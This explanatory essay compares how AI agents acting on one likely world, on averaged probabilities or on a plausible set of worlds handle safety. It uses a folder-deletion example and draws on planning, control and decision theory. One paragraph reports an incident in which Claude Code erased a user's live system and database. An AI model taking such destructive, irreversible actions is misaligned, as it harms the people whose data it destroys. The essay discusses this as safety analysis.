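# Acting on one likely world or on a set of plausible worlds: how an agent's beliefs affect its safety

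## World models, plausible sets and what it means for an action to be safe

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a self-driving car or a program that tidies a file server. To choose well, it needs some account of the current state of the world and of what its actions will do, which researchers call a world model. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines a model as a representation of the state of the world at a particular time, of its dynamics, or of both. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to learned models that predict the consequences of an action, which a planner can query before the agent acts.

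Evidence rarely rules out all but one account of the world, and an action that is safe under one remaining account may be harmful under another. An agent can act as if the best-supported account were true, or it can give each account a probability and maximise expected value. It can also refuse any action that would be unsafe under an account it has not ruled out. If the evidence does not single out one assignment of probabilities, the agent can work with several at once.

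A control problem is separable if an agent can solve it by first finding the best model and then finding the best action in that model. According to the textbook, most control problems are not separable. An agent that wants to delete a folder, for example, faces a problem that can't be split this way.

### Worlds, evidence and the safety map

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a way to decide when an AI agent with a long-term memory may safely act. In one example, the agent has to remove some temporary outputs. According to its memory, a certain directory is disposable. A fresh listing shows recent files, but not whether the path has become a symbolic link, a pointer to some other directory. The agent has permission to delete, and its memory supports deletion, but neither fact rules out that someone has repurposed the directory for shared results.

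Fortune (2026) reported one such accident. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, when the tool erased his live system, including a database with years of course data. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Grigorev got the data back with help from Amazon's cloud support.

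A *world* is one complete hypothesis about the facts, or about how the environment responds to actions, as far as they matter to the decision. When an agent considers deleting a folder, it matters who owns the folder, where the path leads and whether anyone can undo the deletion. The agent can treat worlds that differ only in irrelevant details, such as the contents of unrelated files, as one world, which keeps the task manageable.

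Akewar and Ranjan use *evidence* to mean retrieved memories, current observations, recent tool outputs, and constraints such as permissions. The agent uses this evidence to build its *plausible set*, the worlds it has not ruled out at a stated standard of evidence. Their system first discards worlds that contradict hard facts, for example because they contain an impossible timestamp. It then scores the rest by how badly they fit the evidence and drops those that score above a threshold. The threshold is set using past cases with known answers and is meant to keep the true world in the set with a chosen probability, such as 95%, called the set's coverage.

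The *safety map* is the rule that gives, for each world, the actions that are safe in it. For file operations it might draw on a list of protected paths and a preview of what the command would change. If an action is safe in every world of the plausible set, it is a *certified action*. A single dissenting world is enough to block it. (The formal certificates come later.)

Someone has to write the safety map, because the evidence doesn't supply it, and a wrong map can certify a harmful action even when the true world is in the set. Akewar and Ranjan want the map kept separate from the model that proposes actions, so that a fluent rationale for an action isn't mistaken for proof that it is safe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks actions against the specification,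 but it treats safety as a matter of degree. Each theory of the world gives the action some probability of harm, and the verifier rejects the action if the estimated risk is too high. A yes-or-no safety map also needs a risk threshold wherever the outcome depends partly on chance.

The safety map also determines which worlds the agent may merge. If exactly the same candidate actions are safe in two worlds, the agent can merge them without changing the list of certified actions. Learned world models often compress according to what helps predict reward instead. Wang and colleagues warn that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact the agent needs to act safely. For example, a disposable folder and a shared folder of the same size could look identical to an agent rewarded for freeing disk space.

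### Not knowing the state and not knowing the rules

An agent can be uncertain about the current state, such as whether the path now leads to shared results, or about how the environment works, such as whether the delete command follows a symbolic link and wipes the directory behind it. It can know either one without knowing the other.

The standard formalism for uncertainty about the state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which consists of states, actions, known probabilities of moving from state to state, rewards, and observations that only partly reveal the state. The agent works within this one model, keeping a probability for each state and updating it as observations come in. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study the case where the model itself is in doubt. The agent has a finite list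 of candidate environments, one of which is the real one and stays fixed throughout. Each observation refines the state estimate within every candidate and can also eliminate a candidate. In their small example, one observation after a certain action is possible in only one of the two environments, so an agent that sees it knows which environment it is in.

Uncertainty about the state and uncertainty about the model are formally closer than they look. Bovy, Suilen and Probine (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, showed that a problem with several candidate dynamics can be rewritten as one with a single set of dynamics and several possible starting points, by treating the identity of the environment as a hidden part of the state. The two kinds of uncertainty still differ in where the probabilities come from. Within one model, the agent can use the transition probabilities to work out how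 likely each state is. There may be no probabilities for which model is right, as when experts disagree about how to model a problem, which is the case Bovy and colleagues have in mind. Brice and colleagues add that a good average under an arbitrary prior can hide poor behaviour in one of the candidate models.

Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, represents both kinds of uncertainty with a set of "alternative realities", each of which is a world model together with the states the agent might currently be in. She calls this set a belief. Her example is a car that has to turn left across an oncoming lane. The turn is safe if the oncoming car is fast enough to clear the junction in time, but the two collide if it is slow. The turning car infers speed from colour, and its colour sensor makes errors at a distance. Since the definition of a belief doesn't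 require it to include the true reality, the car can start out with a belief that contains only a false one.

### Four kinds of belief

In *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) distinguish uncertainty due to randomness, as with a coin flip, from uncertainty due to ignorance, which is the only kind that more information can reduce. They then sort learning systems by how each one represents its ignorance.

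A learner that commits to a single hypothesis may still give probabilities for outcomes, but it "pretends full certainty" about the hypothesis itself. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and updates these probabilities on data. A "Levi agent", named after the decision theorist Isaac Levi, uses a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*.

A set of hypotheses is simpler than a distribution over them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the classic version, in which the learner keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data and marks each one only as possible or impossible. This discards information about which hypotheses are more likely. The argument for doing so is that a meaningful prior distribution is hard to specify over a very complex space of hypotheses, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper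 Scoring Rules* (2024) acknowledges.

| Kind of belief | In the folder case | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| One world | The folder is disposable | Most-likely-world agent |
| One distribution over worlds | The folder is shared with probability 0.1 | Averaging agent |
| A set of worlds | Disposable or shared, both still open | Plausible-set agent |
| A set of distributions | Shared with some probability between 0.001 and 0.2 | An agent with a credal set |

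Ordinary data can lead to a credal set rather than a single probability distribution. In *Imprecise probability foundations*, a summer-school lecture, Quaeghebeur (2026) imagines a cheap blood test that cannot tell group A from group B. Of eight people, one is AB, two are O and five are "A or B". If the observed shares serve as probabilities, AB gets 1/8 and O gets 2/8, but the split of the remaining 5/8 between A and B is unknown.

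Suppose an agent must choose one of two treatments for a group of eight people. One person has blood type AB, two have type O, and the other five have type A or B, but the agent doesn't know how many have each. The first treatment has an effectiveness of 0.5 for type A, 0.6 for B, 0.7 for AB and 0.1 for O. The second has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 respectively. The average effectiveness of either treatment could be anywhere from 0.425 to 0.4875, depending on the split. The first is better if most of the five people are B, and the second if most are A. A Bayesian agent would put a prior on the split and get a single expected effectiveness for each treatment. An agent with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, keeps the whole range and then needs a decision rule to choose between the treatments.

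### What each agent does with the folder

In this illustration, deleting the folder has a payoff of +1 if it is disposable and −100 if it has become shared. Leaving it has a payoff of 0. The agent can also check first, which subtracts 0.2 from its payoff, and then delete the folder only if it is disposable. We assume that the check is always right and harms nothing. The probability that the folder is shared is p.

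| Action | If disposable | If shared | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +1 | −100 | 1 − 101p |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 − p |

At p = 0.1, the most-likely-world agent assumes the folder is disposable and deletes it. It would do the same at p = 0.49, where deleting has an expected value of about −48.5. It never checks, whatever p is, because checking scores 0.2 less than deleting in the disposable world and 0.2 less than leaving the folder alone in the shared world. Checking is worthwhile only for an agent that considers both worlds, which is why "find the best model, then act on it" fails here.

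The miners' puzzle in philosophy has this structure. Some miners are in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. In the version in *From Actions to Obligations* (2026), a paper on the logic of duty, blocking the miners' shaft saves ten lives, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking neither is never the best choice in hindsight, but it saves the most lives in expectation unless the agent is more than 90% sure which shaft the miners are in.

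At p = 0.1, the averaging agent expects −9.1 from deleting and 0.7 from checking, so it checks. At p = 0.001, it expects 0.899 from deleting and 0.799 from checking, so it deletes without checking. It switches between the two at p = 0.002. Above p = 0.8, it leaves the folder alone, since a check would probably only confirm that the folder shouldn't be deleted.

The plausible-set agent is not allowed to delete, whether p is 0.1 or 0.001, as long as the shared-folder world is in its set. It is allowed to check, because checking is safe in both worlds. If the check rules out the shared folder, deletion becomes a certified action. The value of p can matter only indirectly, because the standard of evidence determines whether a world with probability 0.001 stays in the set. If the standard were loose enough to drop that world, this agent would also delete without checking.

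So at p = 0.001 the two cautious agents choose differently. Over a thousand such folders, the averaging agent expects to finish 100 points ahead (899 against 799) and to wipe one shared folder. That trade is good if −100 is the right penalty for losing the folder, but if the real loss is −1,000, the agent finishes 800 points behind. The averaging agent therefore needs good estimates of both the probability and the size of the harm. The plausible-set agent can keep deletion blocked without either estimate, but it does need the right worlds in its set and a correct safety map.

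Bengio and colleagues illustrate the same choice with a committee whose members hold theories that fit the data equally well. One of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that nine members put the risk of harm from some action at 1% and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is 9.9%, which would pass a 10% limit. If the tenth member is right, the committee has approved an action that will very probably do harm. Using the highest estimate instead gives a guaranteed upper bound on the true risk, but it also gives a veto to whoever has the most frightening theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore also take account of how plausible each theory is.

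### A constraint is different from a worst-case objective

Planning for the worst case, or *maximin*, is a different rule from the one the plausible-set agent follows. Maximin picks the action whose worst outcome over the set is best. In the folder example, the worst outcomes are −100 for deleting, −0.2 for checking and 0 for leaving, so a maximin agent always leaves the folder alone and the disk never gets cleaned.

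The plausible-set agent treats safety as a constraint. Leaving and checking both satisfy it, so the agent can choose whichever is more useful. When Akewar and Ranjan's system has several certified actions, it can take the one with the highest task reward after subtracting a penalty for severe side effects. A bad estimate of the reward at this stage makes the agent somewhat less useful, but it cannot lead the agent to take an uncertified action.

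Maximin can also choose an action that a safety map rules out. Suppose the disk is about to fill up, so that leaving the folder scores −150 in either world. The worst case is then −100 for deleting now, −150 for leaving the folder and −150.2 for checking first. Maximin therefore deletes the folder, because it selects the action with the least bad worst case, even when that worst case is a disaster. A safety map that marks destroying shared files as unsafe still forbids deletion. Whether that is wise depends on whether the map's author considered full disks.

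Reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, has the same split. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that maximise reward subject to limits on cost from methods that maximise the worst-case return. The survey notes that the two share some mathematics but address different problems. Brice and colleagues and Bovy and colleagues take the worst-case approach in their multi-environment work, looking for the policy whose lowest expected reward across the candidate environments is highest. A high worst-case reward guarantees safety only if the reward function accounts for the harm.

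The usual constraint in reinforcement learning limits expected cost over a whole run, so it allows occasional violations. A stricter constraint has to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's torque limit, where exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. The plausible-set rule is also strict in another way, because the action has to be safe in every retained world, not just on average across them.

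### When the kind of belief makes a difference

Much of the time, all these agents would do the same thing. Their differences affect safety only when three conditions hold at the same time.

An agent's uncertainty affects whether it can act safely only if the action is safe in some plausible worlds and unsafe in others. An agent can be very unsure what is in a folder and still delete it safely if the folder is disposable in every world the agent considers plausible.

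The harm must also be large or irreversible. If the loss from deleting a shared folder is −1 instead of −100, then at p = 0.1 deleting is worth 0.8 and checking 0.7, so the averaging agent deletes, just like the most-likely-world agent. A sensible safety map would probably also be less strict if the agent could restore the folder from a backup. Akewar and Ranjan let their system stage reversible changes and inspect them before committing them. For irreversible actions, such as sending a message or exposing a secret, they require the certificate first.

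Finally, the agent must act before the evidence settles the matter. If the first directory listing had shown the folder's owner, only one world would have remained, leaving nothing to dispute. While the matter is open, the agent also has to choose whether to check, and the most-likely-world agent gets that choice wrong. Sometimes no check is available in time. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot nearing an obstacle that has passed out of view. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner takes it. By the time the robot could discover the mistake, it may be too late to stop.

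## Acting on the single most likely world

The agent that acted on the most likely world did badly with the folder, but in some problems no agent can do better than one that acts on its best estimate. Economists identified an important class of these problems in the 1950s.

### When the best estimate is enough

Suppose a robot has to stop at a mark, and the cost of missing it is the square of the distance by which it misses. The mark is either 8 or 12 metres ahead, with equal probability. If the robot drives u metres, its expected cost is

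½(8 − u)² + ½(12 − u)² = (10 − u)² + 4.

The 4 is the variance of the distance to the mark, and it doesn't depend on u. The robot therefore does best by driving 10 metres, just as it would if it knew the mark was 10 metres away, so it needs only the mean of its belief.

This property is called certainty equivalence. Herbert Simon proved a version of it in 1956 for plans that run over many periods, and Theil (1957) extended it in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*. Under their conditions, the best first action is the one the planner would choose if every uncertain quantity equaled its mean. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil later described a two-step method in which the planner solves the problem as if nothing were uncertain, then replaces the random variables in the solution with their expected values. QuantEcon's online lecture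 *Certainty Equivalence* teaches a two-step method of this kind for what are now called linear-quadratic problems.

In these problems the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, and the noise is additive, so its size doesn't depend on what the agent does. If any of these conditions fails, the best action can depend on how uncertain the agent is. Suppose the mark is known to be 10 metres away but the robot's wheels slip, with a standard deviation of 20% of the distance driven. The expected cost is then (10 − u)² + 0.04u², which is lowest when the robot aims for about 9.6 metres. Hard limits on the controls can have the same effect. According to *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014), acting on the expected disturbance is still optimal under such limits when the agent plans one step ahead, but over longer horizons this result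 extends to only part of the state space.

The theorem is also about the mean, which isn't always the most likely value. They are the same for a normal distribution (a bell curve). But if the mark is at 8 metres with probability 0.6 and at 12 metres with probability 0.4, the mean is 9.6 metres. Driving 9.6 metres gives an average squared error of 3.84, while driving 8 metres, to the most likely position, gives 6.4.

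Acting on the mean can also be worse than acting on the most likely value. In an example from the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence*, an unknown quantity is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01, so its mean is 0. The agent must choose −1 or +1, and its loss is the distance between its choice and the true value. Both choices are equally far from the mean, so an agent acting on the mean may pick +1, which has an average loss of 2.96. Picking −1, the most likely value, has an average loss of 1.

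So the theorem supports acting on the most likely world only when that world is also the average one. Many safety questions have no average world, such as whether a directory is disposable or shared.

### Fitting a model and trusting it

The classic theorem assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied an agent that estimates them from data and treats the fitted model as the truth. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise, and the agent knows the quadratic costs. If the error in the estimated dynamics is at most ε, and ε is small enough, the agent's cost exceeds that of the best possible controller by at most a constant times ε².

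Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a robust controller that allows for model error. The bound on its extra cost shrinks only in proportion to ε. Since the estimation error typically falls with the square root of the number of samples, a hundred times more data cuts the ε² bound by a factor of 100 and the ε bound by a factor of 10. Both are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't settle which controller is better in a given case. But in Dean and colleagues' earlier experiments, the controller that treats the estimates as exact did better once the estimates were good.

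The square arises because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point, so a slightly wrong controller adds very little cost. In a simple example, the state is a single number, and the next state is a times the current state, plus the control, plus noise with variance 1. The cost at each step is the square of the state, regardless of how much control is used. An agent that knew a would cancel the first term exactly, and its average cost would be 1 per step. An agent whose estimate is off by e leaves a remainder of e times the state, and its long-run average cost is 1/(1 − e²).

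| Error e in the estimate | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 1 or more | grows without limit |

An error of 0.1 increases the loss by about 1%. With an error of 1, the controller no longer brings the state back towards zero, and the loss has no upper limit.

The guarantee from Mania and colleagues also holds only if ε is small enough, and guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller ε for the trusting controller than for the robust one. They assume that the objective penalizes every deviation and every use of the controls, and that the system is controllable, meaning that some sequence of actions can move it from any state to any other. They can relax controllability by using an older mathematical bound. They conclude that robustness to model error is important when uncertainty is moderate. How small ε must be depends on the true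 system, and an agent that treats its estimate as certain doesn't track how far off that estimate might be.

Mania and colleagues also considered an agent that keeps learning while it acts. The certainty-equivalent agent does nearly as well as any learner can, as long as its designer adds random noise to its actions. The designer has to add the noise because an agent that is sure of its model has no reason to experiment.

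### Replanning after surprises

Many problems consist of separate steps with uncertain outcomes, such as stacking blocks with a gripper that sometimes drops them. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) described a planner that ignores this uncertainty. The version that won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition kept only the most probable outcome of each action, then used an ordinary planner to solve the simplified problem. It followed the resulting plan until something unexpected happened, then planned again from its current state. The win was surprising because most of the other entrants had worked with the probabilities.

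The competition's block-stacking and box-delivery problems suited this approach because a failed action left the planner roughly where it had been, and the intended outcome was always the most probable one. FF-Replan beat all the regular entries on them. It did badly on problems where an action could lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached, including one where blocks could explode. Yoon and colleagues write that the planner is "completely unaware" of such outcomes, because the simplification has already removed them. FF-Replan also failed every attempt at a travel problem, where the most likely outcomes on their own never led to the goal.

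A later version kept every outcome but dropped the probabilities, in effect letting the planner plan on any possible outcome. It solved the travel problem on every attempt and also outperformed the official entrants of the 2006 competition. The 2006 results are therefore evidence for replanning, but not for acting on the most likely outcome. They were also partly due to forgiving problems, since Yoon and colleagues found that explosions mattered much less in the 2006 exploding-blocks problems than in those of 2004.

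Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, responded by working out which problems require a planner to reason about probabilities. According to *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post that summarises their paper, such a problem must have more than one route to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it ends up on. The problem must also have a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing differently at a point where either choice might still lead to the goal.

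In their example, you are stuck on a roof because your ladder has fallen. You can call for help, and someone will certainly put the ladder back, or you can climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Climbing is quicker and will most likely end in a safe landing, so a planner that keeps only the most likely outcome climbs, even though it couldn't recover from a fatal fall by replanning.

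An agent can use feedback to correct an error only if it can still recover when it discovers the error. Suppose a gripper picks up a block with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it on the table. An agent that always plans for success needs about 1.7 attempts on average, so ignoring failure adds less than one step. A climber with the same odds of success gets only one attempt. If each action has a 1% chance of doing irreversible harm, a planner that keeps only the most likely outcome never considers that harm, but the chance of at least one such accident in a hundred independent actions is 63%.

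If a robot drops a block by chance, its next attempt may well succeed. But if an agent is wrong about which world it is in, replanning with the same model will produce the same mistake. A robot that wrongly believes a door opens inwards will keep pushing it, however many times it replans. Feedback helps in this case only if the agent also revises its belief, and only if the evidence arrives before the harm occurs.

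In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) warn that plans from simplified models like FF-Replan's can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan, and they propose a compromise. Their planner treats some outcomes of each action as normal and the others as exceptions, and it prepares for a limited number of exceptions in each run. The original FF-Replan is the special case with one normal outcome per action and no exceptions. They found that allowing more normal outcomes, or a few exceptions, could improve performance. Allowing one exception would be enough for the planner to consider the climber's fall, though it would then no longer be planning for a single course of events.

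### How improbable the most likely world can be

When the agent can't undo an error, it matters how probable its chosen world is. Suppose the agent has a list of worlds, and the evidence gives each world i a posterior probability pᵢ, meaning its probability once the evidence is taken into account. World 1 has the highest. Assume that these posteriors are correct, so that among all cases with the same evidence, world i is the true one in a fraction pᵢ of them. The agent takes some action that is safe in world 1. That action can do harm only if the true world is one of those where it's unsafe, so

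P(unsafe) = the sum of pᵢ over all worlds where the action is unsafe ≤ 1 − p₁.

The inequality holds because world 1 isn't in the sum, and the other worlds together have probability 1 − p₁. If p₁ is 0.99, the chance that the action is unsafe is at most 1%. A designer who accepts a risk of δ per action could therefore let the agent act only when p₁ is at least 1 − δ. Over a thousand actions, a δ of 0.01 still allows up to ten unsafe ones on average.

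The most-likely-world agent has no such threshold. It acts on world 1 whenever that world is more probable than each of the others, even if its own probability is low. Suppose thirty research teams share a server, and an agent wants to restart it. Given the evidence, the probability that the server is idle is 0.10, and the probability for each team that it alone has a job running is 0.03. The idle world is more than three times as probable as any other, and restarting is safe in it, so the agent restarts the server. But a restart would destroy a team's work in each of the other thirty worlds, so the probability of harm is 30 × 0.03 = 0.90, which is 1 − p₁.

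If the designer had listed only two worlds, "idle" and "in use", the same evidence would have given them probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, and the agent would have left the server alone. The agent's safety therefore depends on how finely the designer divides up the possibilities, even when nothing about the server changes. An agent that averages over the worlds calculates a 90% risk with either list.

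Merging worlds in which exactly the same actions are safe fixes this example, but it stops working if the worlds differ in which other actions are safe. Suppose each team's job could safely move to a different backup machine. Restarting is still unsafe in all thirty worlds, but the safe moves now differ, so the agent can't merge the worlds without losing information it needs. It could regroup the worlds separately for each action, into those where the action is safe and those where it isn't. But that amounts to adding up the probability of harm, which is what the averaging agent does.

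### Choosing the action the model overrates

An agent usually has several actions that are safe in its chosen world, and it takes the one its model rates highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who chooses this way should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimate for each option is right on average, because an option is more likely to be rated highest if its estimate is too high.

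Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate isn't underrated on average. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. It is therefore overrated by at least as much as the best option is. The best option is overrated by zero on average, because its estimate is unbiased, so the average overrating of the option with the highest estimate can't be negative.

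Suppose an agent has ten actions, all worth 0, and its model rates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest rating is at most x with probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The mean of this distribution is about 1.54, so the model overrates the highest-rated action by about 1.54 on average. It overrates that action unless all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand times.

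| Number of equally good actions | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If the agent has to take one of these ten actions, overrating them does no harm, because they're all equally good. The overrating matters when the agent could also do nothing. Suppose doing nothing is worth 1, so that all ten actions are mistakes. With only one action to consider, the agent would rate it above 1 about 16% of the time. With ten, it would rate at least one above 1, and so act, about 82% of the time.

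The overrating shrinks only slowly as the options' true values move further apart. When three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time but still overrates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler's original paper put the overrating at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after finding an error in the simulation.

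Errors do less damage when all the options share them. If a model overrates every action by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and picking the top-rated action doesn't make the error larger. But errors can still differ between actions when an agent rates them all with one model, because a learned model is often least accurate about actions it has little data on. Large overestimates are therefore most likely for unfamiliar actions, which are also the most likely to cause unforeseen harm.

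Safety checks have the same problem if they make mistakes. Suppose ten candidate actions are all harmful, and a checker wrongly passes each one with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 40%. The bound of 1 − p₁ doesn't grow with the number of candidates, as long as the posteriors and the safety map are correct. If world 1 is true, every action it permits is safe, however many the agent searched through. But searching can push the risk up towards the bound. The plan that scores best in world 1 may do so because it relies on something true only in that world, which would likely make it unsafe in others.

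Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates sceptically and combine them with a prior. Suppose that before the analysis, the agent expects actions to be worth 0 on average, with a variance of 1. Action A gets a rating of 3 with an error variance of 4, and action B gets a rating of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected values are 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6 for A and 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 for B, so the agent should prefer B. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these distributions. An agent that acts on the single most likely world can't make this correction at all, because it treats its model as true and so has no record of how wrong each rating might be.

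### When one world is enough

An agent that acts on the single most likely world is a sound choice if its mistakes do little harm. For that, the harm must grow smoothly with the size of the error, the agent must not be able to reach states it can't recover from, and feedback must arrive while it can still correct itself. Its model must also be accurate enough to keep the system stable. A heating controller in an ordinary house could meet these conditions. If its best estimate of tomorrow's weather is wrong, as it may often be, the room gets slightly cold.

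If a mistake could do serious harm, an agent should act on the most likely world only when that world is nearly certain. With the folder example's payoffs of +1 and −100, and the action forbidden in every other world, acting beats doing nothing only if p₁ is above 100/101, or about 99%. The posteriors have to be reliable at probabilities that high, which is hard to achieve with a learned model.

Either way, the designer has to decide when the agent should gather information. If the agent compares many actions, the designer also has to discount the rating of the top-rated one. And someone has to establish in advance that the conditions hold, which means considering the other worlds and what the agent's actions would do in them. An engineer can do that once for a thermostat, but an agent with access to a file server meets a new situation with every command. It would have to consider the other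 worlds itself each time, so it would no longer be acting on a single world.

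## Weighing every world by its probability

The averaging agent takes the action with the highest expected value. For an action a and worlds w, that value is

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability of the world and U(a, w) is the value of the action in it.

An unlikely world still counts in this sum, and it counts more the worse the action would turn out there. A 10% chance that the folder is shared takes 10 points off the value of deleting it, but deleting it can gain at most 1 point. An agent that considers only the most likely world ignores that loss.

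### Thresholds and the value of checking

The averaging agent's two thresholds in the folder example come from simple ratios of the payoffs. Let G be the gain from deleting a disposable folder (1), L the loss from deleting a shared one (100), c the cost of checking (0.2) and p the probability that the folder is shared. The expected values are:

- delete: G(1 − p) − Lp
- check first: G(1 − p) − c
- leave: 0

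Deleting and checking differ only in the last term, so the agent deletes without checking when Lp is less than c, or when p is below c/L = 0.002. Checking is better than leaving when G(1 − p) is more than c, or when p is below 1 − c/G = 0.8. If the agent couldn't check, it would delete only when p was below G/(G + L) = 1/101, or about 0.0099.

If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the agent would start checking at p = 0.0002. The upper threshold would stay at 0.8, because an agent that checks first never destroys a shared folder, however valuable.

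The agent doesn't need a separate rule for when to check, because it can compare the 0.2 it loses by checking with how much the check would raise the expected value of its best choice. When p is below 1/101, the agent would otherwise delete the folder, so a perfect check avoids an average loss of 100p. Above 1/101, it would otherwise leave the folder alone, so the check gains it 1 − p on average. The check adds the most, about 0.99, at p = 1/101, where deleting and leaving have equal expected value. It adds less than 0.2, and so isn't worth making, when p is below 0.002 or above 0.8.

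The agent can use the same sum to decide how far to trust an imperfect check. If the check misses one shared folder in a hundred, checking first has an expected value of 0.8 − 2p, and the agent gives up on the folder at p = 0.4 instead of 0.8.

Most agents face a long series of such choices, and the usual way to plan them is with a POMDP, the model of hidden states described earlier. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) explains how a planner can treat the agent's belief, its current probabilities for the hidden states, as if it were the state. From the current belief, the planner branches on each action the agent might take, then on each observation that might follow, and updates the belief along every branch. It then works back from the ends of the tree to find the first action with the highest expected total.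 Checking who owns a folder scores well if it leads to branches where the agent knows what to do. The method also covers uncertainty about the rules, as long as the designer gives each candidate environment a probability.

### Why a consistent agent would average

Savage gave the best-known argument for averaging. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, he starts from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible world, and sets out seven postulates for those preferences. The first is that the agent can compare any two acts and that its preferences never run in a circle. The second is that its preference between two acts depends only on the worlds where their outcomes differ. If two plans both leave the folder alone when it is shared, the agent's preference between them should depend only on what they do when it is disposable,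 and shouldn't change if both plans also notified the owner of a shared folder.

Savage motivated this postulate with what he called the sure-thing principle. If an agent would prefer one act on learning that the folder is shared, and would also prefer it on learning that the folder is disposable, it should prefer that act without knowing which is true. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) note in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage meant the principle only as informal motivation for two of the postulates.

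He proved from the full set that the agent chooses as if it gave each event a probability and each outcome a utility, and maximised expected utility. Only one assignment of probabilities fits the agent's preferences. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), earlier results had assumed half of this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the probabilities and derived the utilities, while Ramsey and de Finetti assumed that money measures value and derived the probabilities.

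The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that an agent can act as if it held certain probabilities without actually believing them, so we cannot always infer its beliefs from its behaviour.

Ramsey and de Finetti's argument is about bets. An agent that gives the folder a 60% chance of being disposable and a 60% chance of being shared would think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the folder is disposable, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it is shared. If it buys both, it pays $1.20 and is certain to get back exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a bookmaker can construct one against any agent whose betting odds break the rules of probability and, roughly speaking, against no agent whose odds obey them. The article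 also covers weak points in the argument, including that the agent could refuse to bet or never meet a clever bookmaker, and that the same odds would bring it a sure gain if it sold both tickets.

Abraham Wald's argument compares decision rules, which specify an action for each piece of evidence the agent might see, and needs no bets or postulates about preferences. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. A Bayes rule is one that an averaging agent would follow, given some prior. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) showed that, under certain conditions, for any other rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every world.

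The conditions are easiest to meet when the list of worlds is finite. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews the results. With finitely many worlds and finite losses, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, and every Bayes rule whose prior gives each world some probability is admissible. With infinitely many worlds, Wald needed strong continuity and compactness assumptions, which even the textbook problem of estimating the mean of a normal distribution doesn't satisfy. The sample mean is admissible in that problem, but it is only a limit of Bayes rules, not a Bayes rule under any prior. Under somewhat different regularity conditions, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules. Wald's original setting also let the agent make observations one at a time, each adding to its loss, and decide after each whether to stop, so the result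 extends to agents that can check before they act.

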